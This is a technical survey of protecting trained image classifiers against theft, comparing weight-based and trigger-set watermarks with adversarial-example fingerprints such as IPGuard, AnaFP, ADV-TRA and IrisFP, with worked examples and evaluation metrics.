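# Fingerprinting Neural Networks with Adversarial Examples and Universal Perturbations

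## Weight marks and fingerprints: what each needs and costs

Neural network fingerprinting tests whether one network is a copy of another by comparing their outputs on a specially built set of inputs. The fingerprint consists of those inputs and the original network's outputs. The owner extracts it from a finished network without changing the network. The older alternative is a watermark, a signal that the owner trains into the network and later looks for in the suspected copy.

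Both techniques address the commercial threat of model theft. Training takes large datasets, expensive hardware and skilled people, and a thief avoids most of that expense. In *Deep Intellectual Property Protection*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) survey more than 190 contributions on the problem and describe two ways companies supply trained models, neither of which is safe. Some companies ship the whole model to customers, who may break its encryption or ignore the licence. Others keep the model on their own servers and sell answers through a query interface, but a customer can train a substitute on those answers.

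### The owner's problem

Suppose a company has trained an image classifier, and a rival opens a service that behaves suspiciously like it. Like any customer, the company can send images to the service and read the labels it returns, but it cannot inspect the model. *IPGuard* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) uses this threat model. The attacker obtains the classifier through malware, an insider or some other leak, may compress or retrain it slightly, and deploys it under another name. A fingerprint match shows only that the suspect is likely a copy, so the owner then gathers other evidence before going to court.

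Model interfaces return different amounts of information. *Queries, Representation & Detection* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) lists the possibilities: the top label alone, the top few labels, the scores of all classes, or even gradients, which show how the output changes with the input. Cao and colleagues assume the least informative case, where the interface returns only the top label.

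A *classifier* assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. It computes a raw score, or *logit*, for each class and outputs the class with the highest one. A further step converts the logits to probabilities without changing their order. If a photograph gets logits of 5.1 for "cat", 4.9 for "fox" and 0.3 for "lorry", the classifier outputs "cat" with a logit margin of 0.2. The *decision boundary* is the set of inputs whose two highest logits are exactly equal. With a margin of 0.2, the photograph lies close to that boundary. A small, well-chosen change to its pixels would move it across, and the altered picture, which would still look like a cat to a person, would be an *adversarial example*.

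The company's own network is the protected model and the rival's is the suspect model. The suspect is a *copied model* if the rival took the protected model's weights or used *model extraction*, which means training a network on the protected model's answers. It is an *independent model* if the rival trained it without access to the protected model. The problem is hard because an independent model may use the same public data and architecture and be just as accurate, so good performance on ordinary pictures is not evidence of copying.

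### A message in the weights

In *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017) made what they believed to be the first watermark for a deep network. They put it in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, of one convolutional layer. Such a layer is a bank of small filters that slide over the image. The order of the filters is arbitrary, because anyone can shuffle them and rearrange the next layer to match. The method therefore averages the weights over all the filters into a single list, w.

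The owner then draws a secret random matrix X, with one row for each bit of the message. To read a bit, the owner multiplies that bit's row by w, entry by entry, and adds up the products. The bit is 1 if the sum is zero or more, and 0 otherwise.

An ordinary network would yield random bits. To obtain a chosen message, the owner adds a term to the loss, the quantity that training drives down:

E(w) = E₀(w) + λEᵣ(w)

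Here E₀ is the usual loss for the task, Eᵣ is the loss for the mark, and λ sets the balance between them (0.01 in the experiments). To compute Eᵣ, the method maps each sum s to a number between 0 and 1, y = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). It then adds up −ln y for each 1 in the message and −ln(1 − y) for each 0. Training adjusts w and leaves X fixed.

In a toy example with three weights and two bits, let w be (0.4, −0.1, 0.2), and let the rows of X be (1, −1, 0.5) and (−1, 2, 1). The first sum is 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.6, which gives a 1. The second is −0.4 − 0.2 + 0.2 = −0.4, which gives a 0. If the owner's message is 11, the second bit is wrong, and it contributes 0.91 to the mark's loss, against 0.44 from the first. One gradient step of size 0.2 moves w to about (0.35, 0.07, 0.36). The sums become 0.46 and 0.15, so both bits are now 1. Uchida and colleagues did the same with 256 rows and 576 averaged weights,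 while E₀ kept the network good at its task.

The two aims rarely conflict, because many settings of a large network's weights do the task about equally well, and the extra term only steers training towards one of them. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, the marked network had a test error of 7.97% and the unmarked one 8.04%. The mark has to be added during training, though. When Uchida and colleagues adjusted the weights of a finished network directly, without the task loss, the error rose to 10.57% before all the bits were correct.

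The mark is also durable as long as the weights survive. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a trained network, left every bit intact. So did pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero, even when it removed 65% of the layer's weights. At 80%, two of the 256 bits were wrong. Writing a second mark over the first can do more damage. In *Digital Watermarking for Deep Neural Networks*, Nagai, Uchida and colleagues (2018) did this with another 256-bit message. It corrupted 31% of the first message's bits in the layer with 576 averaged weights, but only 0.4% in a layer with 2,304.

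A company that can only query a rival's model cannot read the mark, because that requires multiplying X by the model's weights, which it could get only through a court order or a leak. Even the weights would not help if the rival copied the model by extraction. Nagai and colleagues trained a new network of the same architecture, starting from random weights, on the marked network's predictions. Its test error was 8.40%, close to the original's 8.05%, but 54% of the message bits were wrong, about what random guessing would give.

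### Marks that show up in the answers

Putting the mark in the model's behaviour avoids the first difficulty. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) gave each of 100 abstract images a random class (one swirl of colour became "automobile") and mixed these triggers into the training data. The marked networks gave the assigned label for all 100. Unmarked networks matched the labels at roughly the rate expected by chance, on 7% of the triggers for CIFAR-10 and 1% for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. To check a suspect model, the owner sends it the triggers and counts how many answers match the assigned labels.

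Training the mark in from the start barely changed accuracy, which went from 93.42% to 93.81% on CIFAR-10 and from 74.01% to 73.67% on CIFAR-100. Adding the triggers to an already trained network affected accuracy about as little, but the mark was more fragile. On CIFAR-100, it faded badly after the researchers reset the last layer and retrained the whole network, whereas a mark present from the start held up.

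Adi and colleagues also addressed fraudulent ownership claims, a problem the weight-based scheme had left open. Under that scheme, someone with another person's model could keep drawing matrices until one happened to produce a convincing message. To prevent such fraud, Adi and colleagues have the owner publish a cryptographic *commitment* before any dispute. This is a sealed version of the triggers and labels that nobody can read and the owner cannot later change. Fingerprints need a similar precaution, since anyone with the model can take a fingerprint from it.

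Later designs varied the triggers and the amount of information they carry. *DeepSigns* (2018) uses random images that fall in regions of the network's internal feature space where hardly any training data lie. It generates twenty times as many candidates as it needs, fine-tunes the network on them, and keeps only those that the marked network classifies as intended and the unmarked one does not. *BlackMarks* (Chen, Rouhani and Koushanfar, 2019) embeds a binary signature in a trained model and supplies key inputs for checking it, so reading a message of several bits no longer requires access to the weights.

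One member of this family closely resembles a fingerprint. Le Merrer, Pérez and Trédan (2017), in *Adversarial frontier stitching for remote neural network watermarking*, built their key from adversarial perturbations. They started with correctly classified images and shifted every pixel by a fixed amount ε in whichever direction increased the model's loss. They used the term "true adversaries" for altered images that fooled the model and "false adversaries" for those that moved towards the decision boundary without crossing it. The key contains equal numbers of each.

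The owner then fine-tunes the model until it labels every image in the key correctly. This shifts the boundary locally to take in the true adversaries, while the false ones hold it in place elsewhere. The owner later tests for this altered boundary, which did not exist in the original model. Frontier stitching is therefore a watermark, though it carries no message and the owner can only detect whether it is present.

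Marking a network this way can also reduce its accuracy. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a plain fully connected network lost 0.4% of its accuracy with a key of 20 images and 0.8% with a key of 100, though a recurrent network lost almost nothing. The method also raised false alarms when the perturbation size ε was small, because an unmarked network can often classify a barely altered digit correctly and so pass the test. The false alarms disappeared at the largest ε that Le Merrer and colleagues tried. They assumed that the thief has a bit-for-bit copy, possibly modified afterwards, and left extraction to future work.

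### Leaving the model alone

Fingerprinting omits the fine-tuning step. The owner finds inputs near the decision boundary, which Cao and colleagues do by gradient descent, and records the protected model's existing answers, right or wrong. This leaves the model's accuracy unchanged because it doesn't alter the weights.

An unmarked network can be recognised because training is random. Two networks with the same architecture and training data start from different random weights and settle into different solutions. They agree on nearly all ordinary pictures, but their boundaries between classes differ. A thief who copies the weights also copies these boundaries, and light retraining moves them only a little.

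*DeepSigns* avoids adversarial inputs because different models for the same task often have highly correlated boundaries, so agreement near them would prove little. Results from Cao and colleagues suggest that this serious objection holds for some adversarial inputs but not others. They trained 50 independent networks on CIFAR-10 with the protected model's architecture and compared answers on 100 inputs. None of these networks agreed with the protected model on more than 9 of Cao and colleagues' own near-boundary inputs, but one agreed on 66 when the inputs came from the simple one-step method that Le Merrer and colleagues had used. Being adversarial is evidently not enough to make an input a good fingerprint, and much of the research on fingerprints concerns which adversarial inputs to choose.

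Cao and colleagues set five goals for a fingerprint. *Fidelity* means that the method does not reduce the protected model's accuracy, which every fingerprint achieves by construction. *Effectiveness* means that the test flags an exact copy. *Robustness* means that it still flags a copy that has been fine-tuned, retrained or compressed. *Uniqueness* means that it does not flag independent models. *Efficiency* means that the fingerprint takes little effort to build and check, which matters to an owner who updates the model often and needs a new fingerprint each time.

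Researchers do not always mean the same thing by "robust" and "efficient". Godinot and colleagues count extraction among the changes that a robust fingerprint should survive, while Cao and colleagues did not test it. A claim of robustness is therefore of little use unless the reader knows which changes it covers. By efficiency, Godinot and colleagues mean needing few queries to the suspect model and few data samples.

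Robustness also trades off against uniqueness. An input far from the decision boundary, such as a clear photograph of a cat, will be labeled "cat" by every altered copy of the protected model, but also by every decent independent model. If the input is exactly on the boundary, an independent model is unlikely to give the same label except by chance, but the slightest retraining may change the copy's label too. A useful input is close enough to the boundary for its label to be peculiar to the protected model, but far enough away for that label to withstand some tampering.

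### Choosing between them

The practical differences come down to when the owner has to act, what the check requires and what it can convey.

| Method | When the owner makes it | What the check needs | What it conveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-based mark | During training or fine-tuning | The suspect's weights | A chosen message, 256 bits in the main tests |
| Trigger-set mark | During training or fine-tuning | Labels from queries | Chosen labels; a binary signature in BlackMarks |
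| Frontier stitching | During fine-tuning | Labels from queries | Presence or absence |
| Fingerprint | Any time after training | Labels from queries | A match with the protected model |

The usual argument for fingerprints is accuracy. Cao and colleagues write that watermarking inevitably reduces it. They cite a 0.5% loss from embedding just 20 marked inputs in a model for ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They say that redesigning one leading architecture took many trials to gain about 1% on the same task, and that even a 1% loss would be intolerable in medicine or finance.

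"Inevitably" is too strong, because marking a network does not always reduce its accuracy. The marked network of Uchida and colleagues did slightly better than the unmarked one, as did the CIFAR-10 networks of Adi and colleagues. *DeepSigns* reports that networks with 20 trigger inputs matched or beat their unmarked baselines on MNIST and CIFAR-10, in one case with 81.46% against 78.47%, and suggests that the extra training may have slightly reduced overfitting. These are small tasks, however, and the ImageNet figure may be a better guide to large ones. The loss of accuracy from a mark is usually small and hard to predict, whereas a fingerprint causes none.

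Timing seems to us the weightier consideration, and it does not depend on anyone's benchmark.

The owner must put a weight mark in the model before it is stolen, so marking can't help an owner who cannot retrain the model or whose unmarked model has already leaked. To take a fingerprint, the owner needs only a surviving copy of the protected model and can wait until they suspect theft.

Marks work better than fingerprints when the owner wants to know who leaked the model. Nagai and colleagues propose fine-tuning a separate copy for each customer with its own message, which the owner can read from a leaked copy to identify the customer. Fingerprinting cannot distinguish identical copies, because they all give the same answers. It relies on whatever peculiarities training left in the model, so the owner cannot choose the identifying trait.

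That lack of choice also means that nobody can calculate a fingerprint's chance of a false match in advance. For a watermark, the owner can calculate that chance. If the trigger labels are drawn at random from ten classes, an unmarked model has a one-in-ten chance of matching each label, whatever it answers. A fingerprint's answers aren't drawn at random, and an independent model may share them because it learned from the same data. Godinot and colleagues note that fingerprinting, unlike watermarking, has no theoretical guarantee on its rate of false alarms. The owner has to measure that rate on real independent models.

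### Scoring a test

The basic measurement is the *matching rate*, the share of fingerprint inputs on which the suspect model gives the same answer as the protected model. A suspect that agrees on 87 of 100 inputs has a matching rate of 0.87. The owner flags every suspect whose matching rate is at or above some threshold.

Researchers evaluate a fingerprint on models of known origin by measuring how well the matching rate separates copied models from independent ones. In a hypothetical test, four copied models have matching rates of 0.98, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.30. Of twenty independent models, one scores 0.65, one scores 0.40 and the other eighteen score below 0.20.

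The *AUC* is the chance that a randomly picked copy scores higher than a randomly picked independent model. Four copies and twenty independent models make 80 pairs. The two highest-scoring copies score above all twenty independent models, the third above nineteen and the fourth above eighteen. The copy therefore scores higher in 77 of the 80 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.96. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.0.

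The *TPR at 5% FPR* (true positive rate at a 5% false positive rate) is the share of copies that the owner catches while wrongly flagging at most 5% of independent models, which here allows one false flag in twenty. With a threshold of 0.5, the owner flags the independent model at 0.65 and catches three of the four copies, so the score is 75%. Lowering the threshold to 0.30 would catch the last copy but also flag a second independent model. The owner therefore misses a quarter of the copies even though the AUC is 0.96. Godinot and colleagues prefer TPR at 5% FPR to AUC because wrongful accusations are harmful.

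Cao and colleagues point out that the AUC also ignores the size of the gap between the scores of copies and those of independent models. If every copy scores 0.90 and every independent model 0.10, the AUC is 1. It is also 1 if the scores are 0.51 and 0.50, although the next suspect could easily be misclassified. Their alternative, the *ARUC*, takes the share of copies caught or the share of independent models cleared, whichever is smaller, at every threshold from 0 to 1 and averages the results. The ARUC is 0.80 in the first case and 0.01 in the second.

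## Making fingerprints from points near the decision boundary

Fingerprint inputs should lie near the decision boundary but not on it, and the main choice in building a fingerprint is how far away to put them. If light retraining moves each logit of a copied model by up to 0.15, the earlier photograph with logits of 5.1 for "cat" and 4.9 for "fox" could end up with 4.95 and 5.05, and the copy would label it "fox". A photograph with a margin of 10 would keep its label after much larger changes to the model, but independent models would probably give it the same label too.

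Adversarial examples have the same trade-off. Cao and colleagues made 100 of them on CIFAR-10 with the one-step method, which can push inputs well past the boundary. Every copied model matched the protected model on at least 74, but one independent network matched on 78, so no threshold could separate the two groups. They also tried a version that takes many tiny steps and stops as soon as the protected model's answer changes, which leaves the input barely across the boundary. No independent model matched on more than 3 of those inputs, but one heavily pruned copy matched on only 9.

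### Searching for a chosen margin

IPGuard, the method that Cao and colleagues propose, lets the owner set the margin directly. For each fingerprint input, the owner picks two classes, i and j, and starts from an input that the protected model labels i. The owner then changes the input, leaving the model's weights alone, to minimise this loss:

ReLU(Zᵢ − Zⱼ + k) + ReLU(max Zₜ − Zᵢ)

Zᵢ and Zⱼ are the logits of the two classes, and max Zₜ is the highest logit among all the others. ReLU(s) equals s when s is positive and 0 otherwise, and k is the margin the owner wants. The loss term containing k reaches zero once Zⱼ exceeds Zᵢ by at least k. The other term reaches zero once Zᵢ exceeds max Zₜ, which keeps the input near the boundary between i and j rather than between another pair.

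Suppose that partway through the search the logits are 2.0 for i, 2.4 for j and 1.1 for the highest of the other classes, with k = 0.5. The first part of the loss is 2.0 − 2.4 + 0.5 = 0.1, and the second is zero because 1.1 − 2.0 is negative. The protected model already predicts j, but the search continues because j's lead over i is only 0.4, less than k. Another step might bring the logits for i and j to 1.95 and 2.47. The lead is then 0.52, so the loss is zero and the search stops. If a third class had a logit of 2.2 instead of 1.1 before that step, it would have been ahead of i, so the second part of the loss would have been 0.2 and the total 0.3.

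Cao and colleagues ran the search with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, and allowed up to 1,000 steps per input, though most inputs needed only a few. They repeated the search with different starting inputs and class pairs, to sample many parts of the boundary, until they had 100 points. Raising the number of points to 10,000 barely improved the results.

Cao and colleagues started each point from either a training image or random noise, and pushed it towards either a random class or the class with the lowest logit. Training images pushed towards their least likely class gave the best fingerprints. Cao and colleagues guess that the boundary is more distinctive there. This is plausible, since training does little to fix exactly where the boundary between, say, lorries and frogs lies, and chance may place it differently in each network.

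No formula gives the best k. As Cao and colleagues increased k, the matching rates of copies rose faster than those of independent models at first and more slowly later, so the gap between them was widest at an intermediate k, which varied with the network. On ImageNet, the results had still not begun to worsen at k = 200. An owner therefore needs both copied and independent models to tune k, even though the search for fingerprint points uses only the protected model.

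### How IPGuard's points performed

Cao and colleagues tested the method on one protected model for each of three datasets. They made the copies by fine-tuning the protected model, by resetting its last layer and retraining, and by pruning either single weights or whole filters. They stopped pruning when it lowered accuracy by more than three percentage points, reasoning that a thief wants a model that still works. The 80 independent models for CIFAR-10 were 50 networks with the protected model's architecture, 20 with other architectures and 10 random forests, which are collections of decision trees. CIFAR-100 had the same mix.

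| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied models | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Independent models | 80 | 80 | 10 |
| Matching rates of copies | 0.71–1.00 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.90–1.00 |
| Highest matching rate of an independent model | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| ARUC of IPGuard | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| ARUC of the Carlini-Wagner attack | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Time for 100 points, IPGuard | 38 seconds | 4 minutes | 2.1 hours |
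| Time for 100 points, Carlini-Wagner | 5.6 hours | 8.5 hours | 33.9 hours |

On CIFAR-10, any threshold from 0.10 to 0.71 flags all 15 copies and none of the 80 independent models. Above 0.71, the owner starts to miss the copies with the most filters removed, but still flags 11 copies at a threshold of 1.00. The ARUC is high, at 0.94, because this range is wide. The one-step method had an ARUC of 0.63 and the tiny-step method 0.59.

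Fine-tuning and retraining hardly affected the fingerprint. Even after the last layer was reset and all the weights were retrained, the copies matched on at least 99 of the 100 inputs on every dataset. Removing filters did more damage. The copy that scored 0.71 had lost seven sixteenths of the filters in each pruned layer, and its accuracy had fallen from 91% to 88%.

The Carlini-Wagner attack is a well-known method that searches for the smallest change that will give an image a chosen wrong label. Its fingerprints were as good as IPGuard's, but took much longer to make. IPGuard saves time by not looking for the smallest change, because the changes in a fingerprint can be visible, while an attacker may need to hide them. On CIFAR-100, IPGuard's changes were about twice as large, with an average length of 1.29 against 0.64. (The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared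 pixel differences.) IPGuard's speed advantage shrinks on bigger tasks, from a factor of more than 500 on CIFAR-10 to 16 on ImageNet.

The ImageNet results are weaker evidence of uniqueness than they look. All ten independent models were ready-made networks whose architectures differed from the protected model's, because Cao and colleagues lacked the resources to train more. An independent network with the same architecture and training data as the protected model is most likely to match by accident, and only the two CIFAR tests included such networks.

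Cao and colleagues also did not test model extraction, which is a larger gap. All of their copies started with the protected model's weights and therefore with its boundary. An extracted copy learns only from the protected model's answers, usually to fairly ordinary inputs, so its boundary need not match the original at 100 unusual points. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and suggest that an attacker might evade the fingerprint by *distillation*, which means training one model to reproduce another's outputs.

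*MarginFinger* (Liu and Zhong, 2024) did include extraction in its tests. The method trains a conditional generative adversarial network, which learns to produce new images of a requested class, and adds a loss term that controls how far those images lie from the protected model's boundary. Against three extraction attacks, fine-tuning, pruning and transfer learning, the ARUC was 0.186 on CIFAR-10 and 0.153 on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. These scores improved on the best competing method by 400% and 380%, so that method must have scored below 0.05. The models differ from those of Cao and colleagues, so the figures are not directly comparable with 0.94. Still, a score of 0.186 leaves at best a narrow range of usable thresholds, and controlling the distance well evidently did not make extracted copies easy to recognise.

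### Calculating the distance

IPGuard fixes the margin in logits, which can correspond to very different distances in pixels. A margin of 0.5 puts the input about 0.06 past the boundary if class j gains 8 on class i per unit of distance, but 0.5 past if it gains only 1. The best distance also depends on how much tampering shifts the logits at that input and on how far the input can go before other networks start giving the same wrong answer. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) introduced AnaFP, which derives a range of acceptable distances for each input.

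AnaFP starts from *anchors*, training images that the protected model classifies correctly with a large logit margin. For each anchor, it uses the Carlini-Wagner attack to find the smallest change δ that alters the protected model's label. Adding δ would put the image on the decision boundary, so AnaFP adds τδ, where the stretch factor τ is greater than 1, to move it past the boundary in the same direction. The fingerprint consists of the resulting image and the label that the protected model gives it.

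The stretch factor has to satisfy

1 + 2ε/(c‖δ‖) < τ < m/(2L‖δ‖)

where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ. The lower bound is for robustness and the upper bound for uniqueness.

A copy of the protected model must still give the fingerprint image its new label. Suppose a thief's alterations can shift any logit at that image by at most ε. In the worst case, the new label's logit falls by ε and the logit of the anchor's original label rises by ε, so the new label stays ahead only if its lead in the protected model is more than 2ε. That lead is zero on the boundary and grows beyond it at some rate c per unit of distance. Since δ is the shortest way to the boundary, it points straight across, in the direction in which the lead changes fastest. The image lies (τ − 1)‖δ‖ past the boundary, so the lead there is roughly c(τ − 1)‖δ‖. Setting this above 2ε and solving for τ gives the lower bound.

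For uniqueness, an independent model should still give the fingerprint image the anchor's original label, so that it does not match the fingerprint. Let m be the smallest logit margin that any independent model gives that label at the anchor, and let L be the most that any independent model's logits can change per unit of distance (a *Lipschitz constant*). The fingerprint image is τ‖δ‖ away from the anchor, so the original label's logit can fall by at most Lτ‖δ‖ and a competitor's can rise by at most the same amount. The image therefore keeps the original label if m is greater than 2Lτ‖δ‖, which rearranges into the upper bound.

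For example, let ‖δ‖ = 0.5, c = 8, ε = 1, m = 6 and L = 3. The lower bound on τ is 1 + 2/(8 × 0.5) = 1.5, and the upper bound is 6/(2 × 3 × 0.5) = 2. We set τ = 1.75, halfway between them. The image is then 0.375 past the boundary, where the protected model's lead is about 8 × 0.375 = 3. Tampering can reduce that lead by up to 2, which leaves about 1, so the copy still gives the fingerprint's label. For an independent model, moving the image by 0.875 can reduce the original label's margin of 6 by at most 2 × 3 × 0.875 = 5.25, so the label does not change.

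If the thief alters the copy more heavily and ε rises to 3, the lower bound becomes 1 + 6/4 = 2.5, while the upper bound is still 2. No value of τ satisfies both, so AnaFP discards the anchor. An image far enough out to survive the tampering might also fool an independent model.

The formula also explains the choice of anchors. The upper bound rises with m, so an image that other networks classify confidently leaves more room. Yang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by grouping anchors by the protected model's own margin. Anchors with margins below 2.5 produced no valid fingerprints, those between 2.5 and 5 produced three, and those above 5 produced 57.

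### From a guarantee to an estimate

If the bounds held exactly, every copy would match every fingerprint and no independent model would match any. Two steps in the derivation of the lower bound weaken this guarantee. The lead of c(τ − 1)‖δ‖ is a linear approximation, but a real network's logits are nonlinear. The proof also compares only the new label with the original one, although in a network with ten classes, a third class could score higher than both.

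In practice, nobody can compute ε, m and L exactly, because they are extremes over all possible copies and all possible independent models. Yang and colleagues estimate them from a *reference pool*, a set of models that the owner trains or gathers. Their pool contained six copies, made by fine-tuning and distillation, and six independent models. Since ε depends on where the fingerprint image lies, and therefore on τ, AnaFP cannot calculate the lower bound in advance. It tries 500 values of τ between 1 and the upper bound, measures ε on the pool's copies at each one, and discards the values that fall below the resulting lower bound. From the rest, it picks the value whose distance to the nearer bound is largest.

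Even with only six independent models, the worst cases turned out to be too strict. Yang and colleagues therefore replaced them with quantiles. A setting of 0.3/0.7 takes m from the 30th percentile of the independent models' margins and L from the 70th percentile of their Lipschitz constants. For ε they kept the maximum, since that choice made little difference. On CIFAR-10 the settings gave these results:

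| Setting for m / L | Valid fingerprints | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 / 0.9 | 0 | – |
| 0.2 / 0.8 | 0 | – |
| 0.3 / 0.7 | 11 | 0.848 |
| 0.4 / 0.6 | 33 | 0.906 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 56 | 0.957 |
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 103 | 0.959 |
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 228 | 0.951 |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 428 | 0.938 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 1,158 | 0.896 |

The two strictest settings produced no fingerprints. Yang and colleagues used 0.5/0.5, which takes the median of both quantities, so about half of the independent models have a smaller margin at the anchor than the formula assumes, and about half have logits that change faster than it assumes. The inequality does not give a guarantee for those models. The formula is still a sensible rule for choosing distances, but the owner has to test it.

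Requiring τ to lie between the two bounds seems to be worthwhile. Yang and colleagues compared this rule with simpler ways of setting τ. Placing every image exactly at its lower bound, or exactly at its upper bound, without checking that the other bound allowed it, worked worst. Giving all images the same lead in probability, which is similar to IPGuard's k, worked better. Choosing any τ between the two bounds worked better still, even right next to one of them, and values in the middle of the range worked best. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from discarding anchors that have no acceptable distance.

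The AUC levelled off once the reference pool held about six copies of the protected model and about six independent models. It was still 0.912 when the copies in the pool were all fine-tuned versions of the protected model and the independent models all shared its architecture. The test used 120 other copies and 120 other independent models.

Distilled copies were still difficult to identify, with an AUC of 0.756 compared with 0.979 for fine-tuned copies, even though the reference pool contained distilled models. Based on the formula, this may be because a network trained afresh on another's outputs can have quite different logits at an unusual input, which makes ε large and leaves no possible values for τ.

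AnaFP is also slower than IPGuard. It took 33 minutes to make the fingerprints for a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, while IPGuard took about one minute on the same machine. Yang and colleagues note that AnaFP works only for classifiers. A model that predicts a price or a temperature has no class boundaries to push an input across.

### Chains of images across several boundaries

Each input in IPGuard and AnaFP tests one spot on the boundary between two classes. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *United We Stand, Divided We Fall*, consider this weak because many isolated points near the boundary fail when tampering moves it, and because two unrelated networks may happen to share parts of a boundary. Their method, ADV-TRA, instead uses *adversarial trajectories*, which are sequences of images that approach a boundary, cross it and continue to other boundaries.

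ADV-TRA builds a sequence of images, starting from an ordinary image and moving towards a target class. At each step it shifts every pixel by the same amount, up or down, in whichever direction makes the protected model favour the target class more. It optimises the step sizes so that the model first assigns the image to the target class at the last step, shrinking all the steps if the change comes too early and enlarging them if it comes too late. A further loss term makes each step a fixed fraction of the one before (0.9 in the experiments), so that the images lie closer together near the boundary.

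Suppose the path has three steps and the boundary lies 7 brightness levels away. Steps of 4, 3.6 and 3.24 levels cross it too early, since the first two add up to 7.6. Multiplying all three by 0.9 gives 3.6, 3.24 and 2.92, so the first two reach 6.84 and the third crosses the boundary. ADV-TRA then continues into the target class with the same steps in reverse order, so that the sequence covers both sides of the boundary. The last image becomes the starting point for a path to another class. ADV-TRA chains ten such paths together for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

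To compare a suspect model with the protected one, the owner sends the suspect model every image in a trajectory and measures the share on which the two models' answers differ, called the *mutation rate*. The trajectory counts as a match if this rate is below 0.5, so a copy can differ on nearly half the images and still match. The final score, the *detection rate*, is the share of trajectories that match.

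On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues tested 50 copies and 50 independent models. The average mutation rate was at most 0.39 for any type of copy and at least 0.71 for any type of independent model. Detection rates were at least 0.61 for copies and at most 0.14 for independent models. The lowest detection rate for copies came from adversarial training, in which the thief keeps training the network on adversarial examples with their correct labels. This attack is difficult for such fingerprints because it moves the boundary where the fingerprint inputs lie.

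The AUC was 1.0 on both CIFAR datasets and 0.96 on ImageNet. Longer retraining made copies harder to detect on ImageNet than on CIFAR-100. After Xu and colleagues reset a copy's last layer and retrained the whole network for 50 passes through the data, its detection rate was 0.72 on CIFAR-100 but 0.29 on ImageNet. The ImageNet rate was still about twice the highest rate for an independent model.

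Xu and colleagues also tested three extraction attacks. They report the F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected, and is 1 when both are perfect. For two of the attacks, the score was 0.90 and 0.93 on CIFAR-100. For the third, in which the thief has no real data and sees only labels, it was 0.67 on CIFAR-100 and 0.58 on ImageNet. All the extracted networks had the same architecture as the protected model, which probably made them easier to recognise than networks whose architecture the thief had chosen.

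Another of their experiments suggests that these results depend more on crossing several decision boundaries than on the chain of gradually changing images. Trajectories that crossed only one boundary did poorly, sometimes worse than a method based on isolated inputs. The share of copies caught at a 1% false positive rate rose steeply as the trajectories passed through more classes, approaching 100% on the CIFAR datasets at about six classes. An independent network may agree with the protected model along one boundary, but it is much less likely to agree along several in turn.

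Longer trajectories helped at first, but the AUC stayed at 1.0 for lengths from 20 to 180 images and fell to 0.94 at 320. With 320 images, the steps are so small that some paths get stuck before they reach the boundary.

The method also needs many more queries than IPGuard. Each trajectory has ten paths of four images each, two on the way to the boundary and two beyond it, which makes 40 images. Xu and colleagues used 100 trajectories, or 4,000 images, while IPGuard used 100 images. The owner of a suspicious service may charge for each query or notice the queries.

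### Points where all the classes nearly tie

*IrisFP* (Geng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) places each input near the point where all the decision boundaries meet. At that point, each of the C classes would have the same probability, 1/C. IrisFP aims slightly to one side of it by giving a randomly chosen target class a probability of 1/C + b and dividing the rest equally among the others. With ten classes and b = 0.2, the target gets 0.30 and each of the other nine gets about 0.078. Gradient descent then adjusts an ordinary image until the protected model's output is close to this distribution, with a penalty that keeps the change small.

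Geng and colleagues argue that such a point is both distinctive and fairly stable. At an ordinary boundary point, two classes might have probabilities of 0.52 and 0.46, and a small shift reverses their order. Here the target has only 0.30, but the other nine classes have about 0.078 each. This advantage is less decisive than it seems, because that lead equals a logit margin of about 1.35, and an owner using IPGuard could simply set k to 1.35. In an altered copy, any of the nine other classes could also overtake the target.

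IrisFP's results suggest that the location of these inputs helps little by itself. On CIFAR-10, the inputs alone gave an AUC of 0.691, about the same as the 0.675 for IPGuard's points. The full method reached 0.893, so most of the improvement came from IrisFP's later steps.

The method turns each input into five slightly different images and gives each image its own random target class. The protected model might label five nearly identical pictures "frog", "ship", "deer", "lorry" and "cat". An independent model tends to give all five the same label, in which case it can match at most one of the targets.

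IrisFP then uses a reference pool of nine copies and nine independent models to find out which groups work. For each group it calculates the average matching rate of the copies and of the independent models, along with the standard deviations, which measure how much the rates vary. It ranks the groups by the difference between the averages divided by a combined standard deviation, a statistic known as Cohen's d:

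d = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √((σ₁² + σ₂²)/2)

Here μ₁ and σ₁ are the average and standard deviation for copies, and μ₂ and σ₂ are the same measures for independent models. If the copies average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the independent models average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, then d is 0.6/0.158, or about 3.8. IrisFP keeps the 40 groups with the highest d.

Each group also has its own threshold, which is as many standard deviations below the copies' average as it is above the independent models' average. In the example, the threshold is 0.4, two standard deviations from each average, so a suspect matches the group if it agrees on at least two of the five images. The final score is the share of the 40 groups that the suspect matches.

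Selecting the best inputs without grouping them raised the AUC on CIFAR-10 from 0.691 to 0.748. Combining grouping and selection raised it to 0.812 with one threshold for all groups and to 0.893 with separate thresholds. For the same architecture, ResNet-18, the AUC on four other datasets ranged from 0.854 to 0.940. The number and size of the groups also affected the AUC. With 200 queries on CIFAR-100, it was 0.916 for 40 groups of five, 0.872 for 100 groups of two, and 0.842 for 10 groups of 20.

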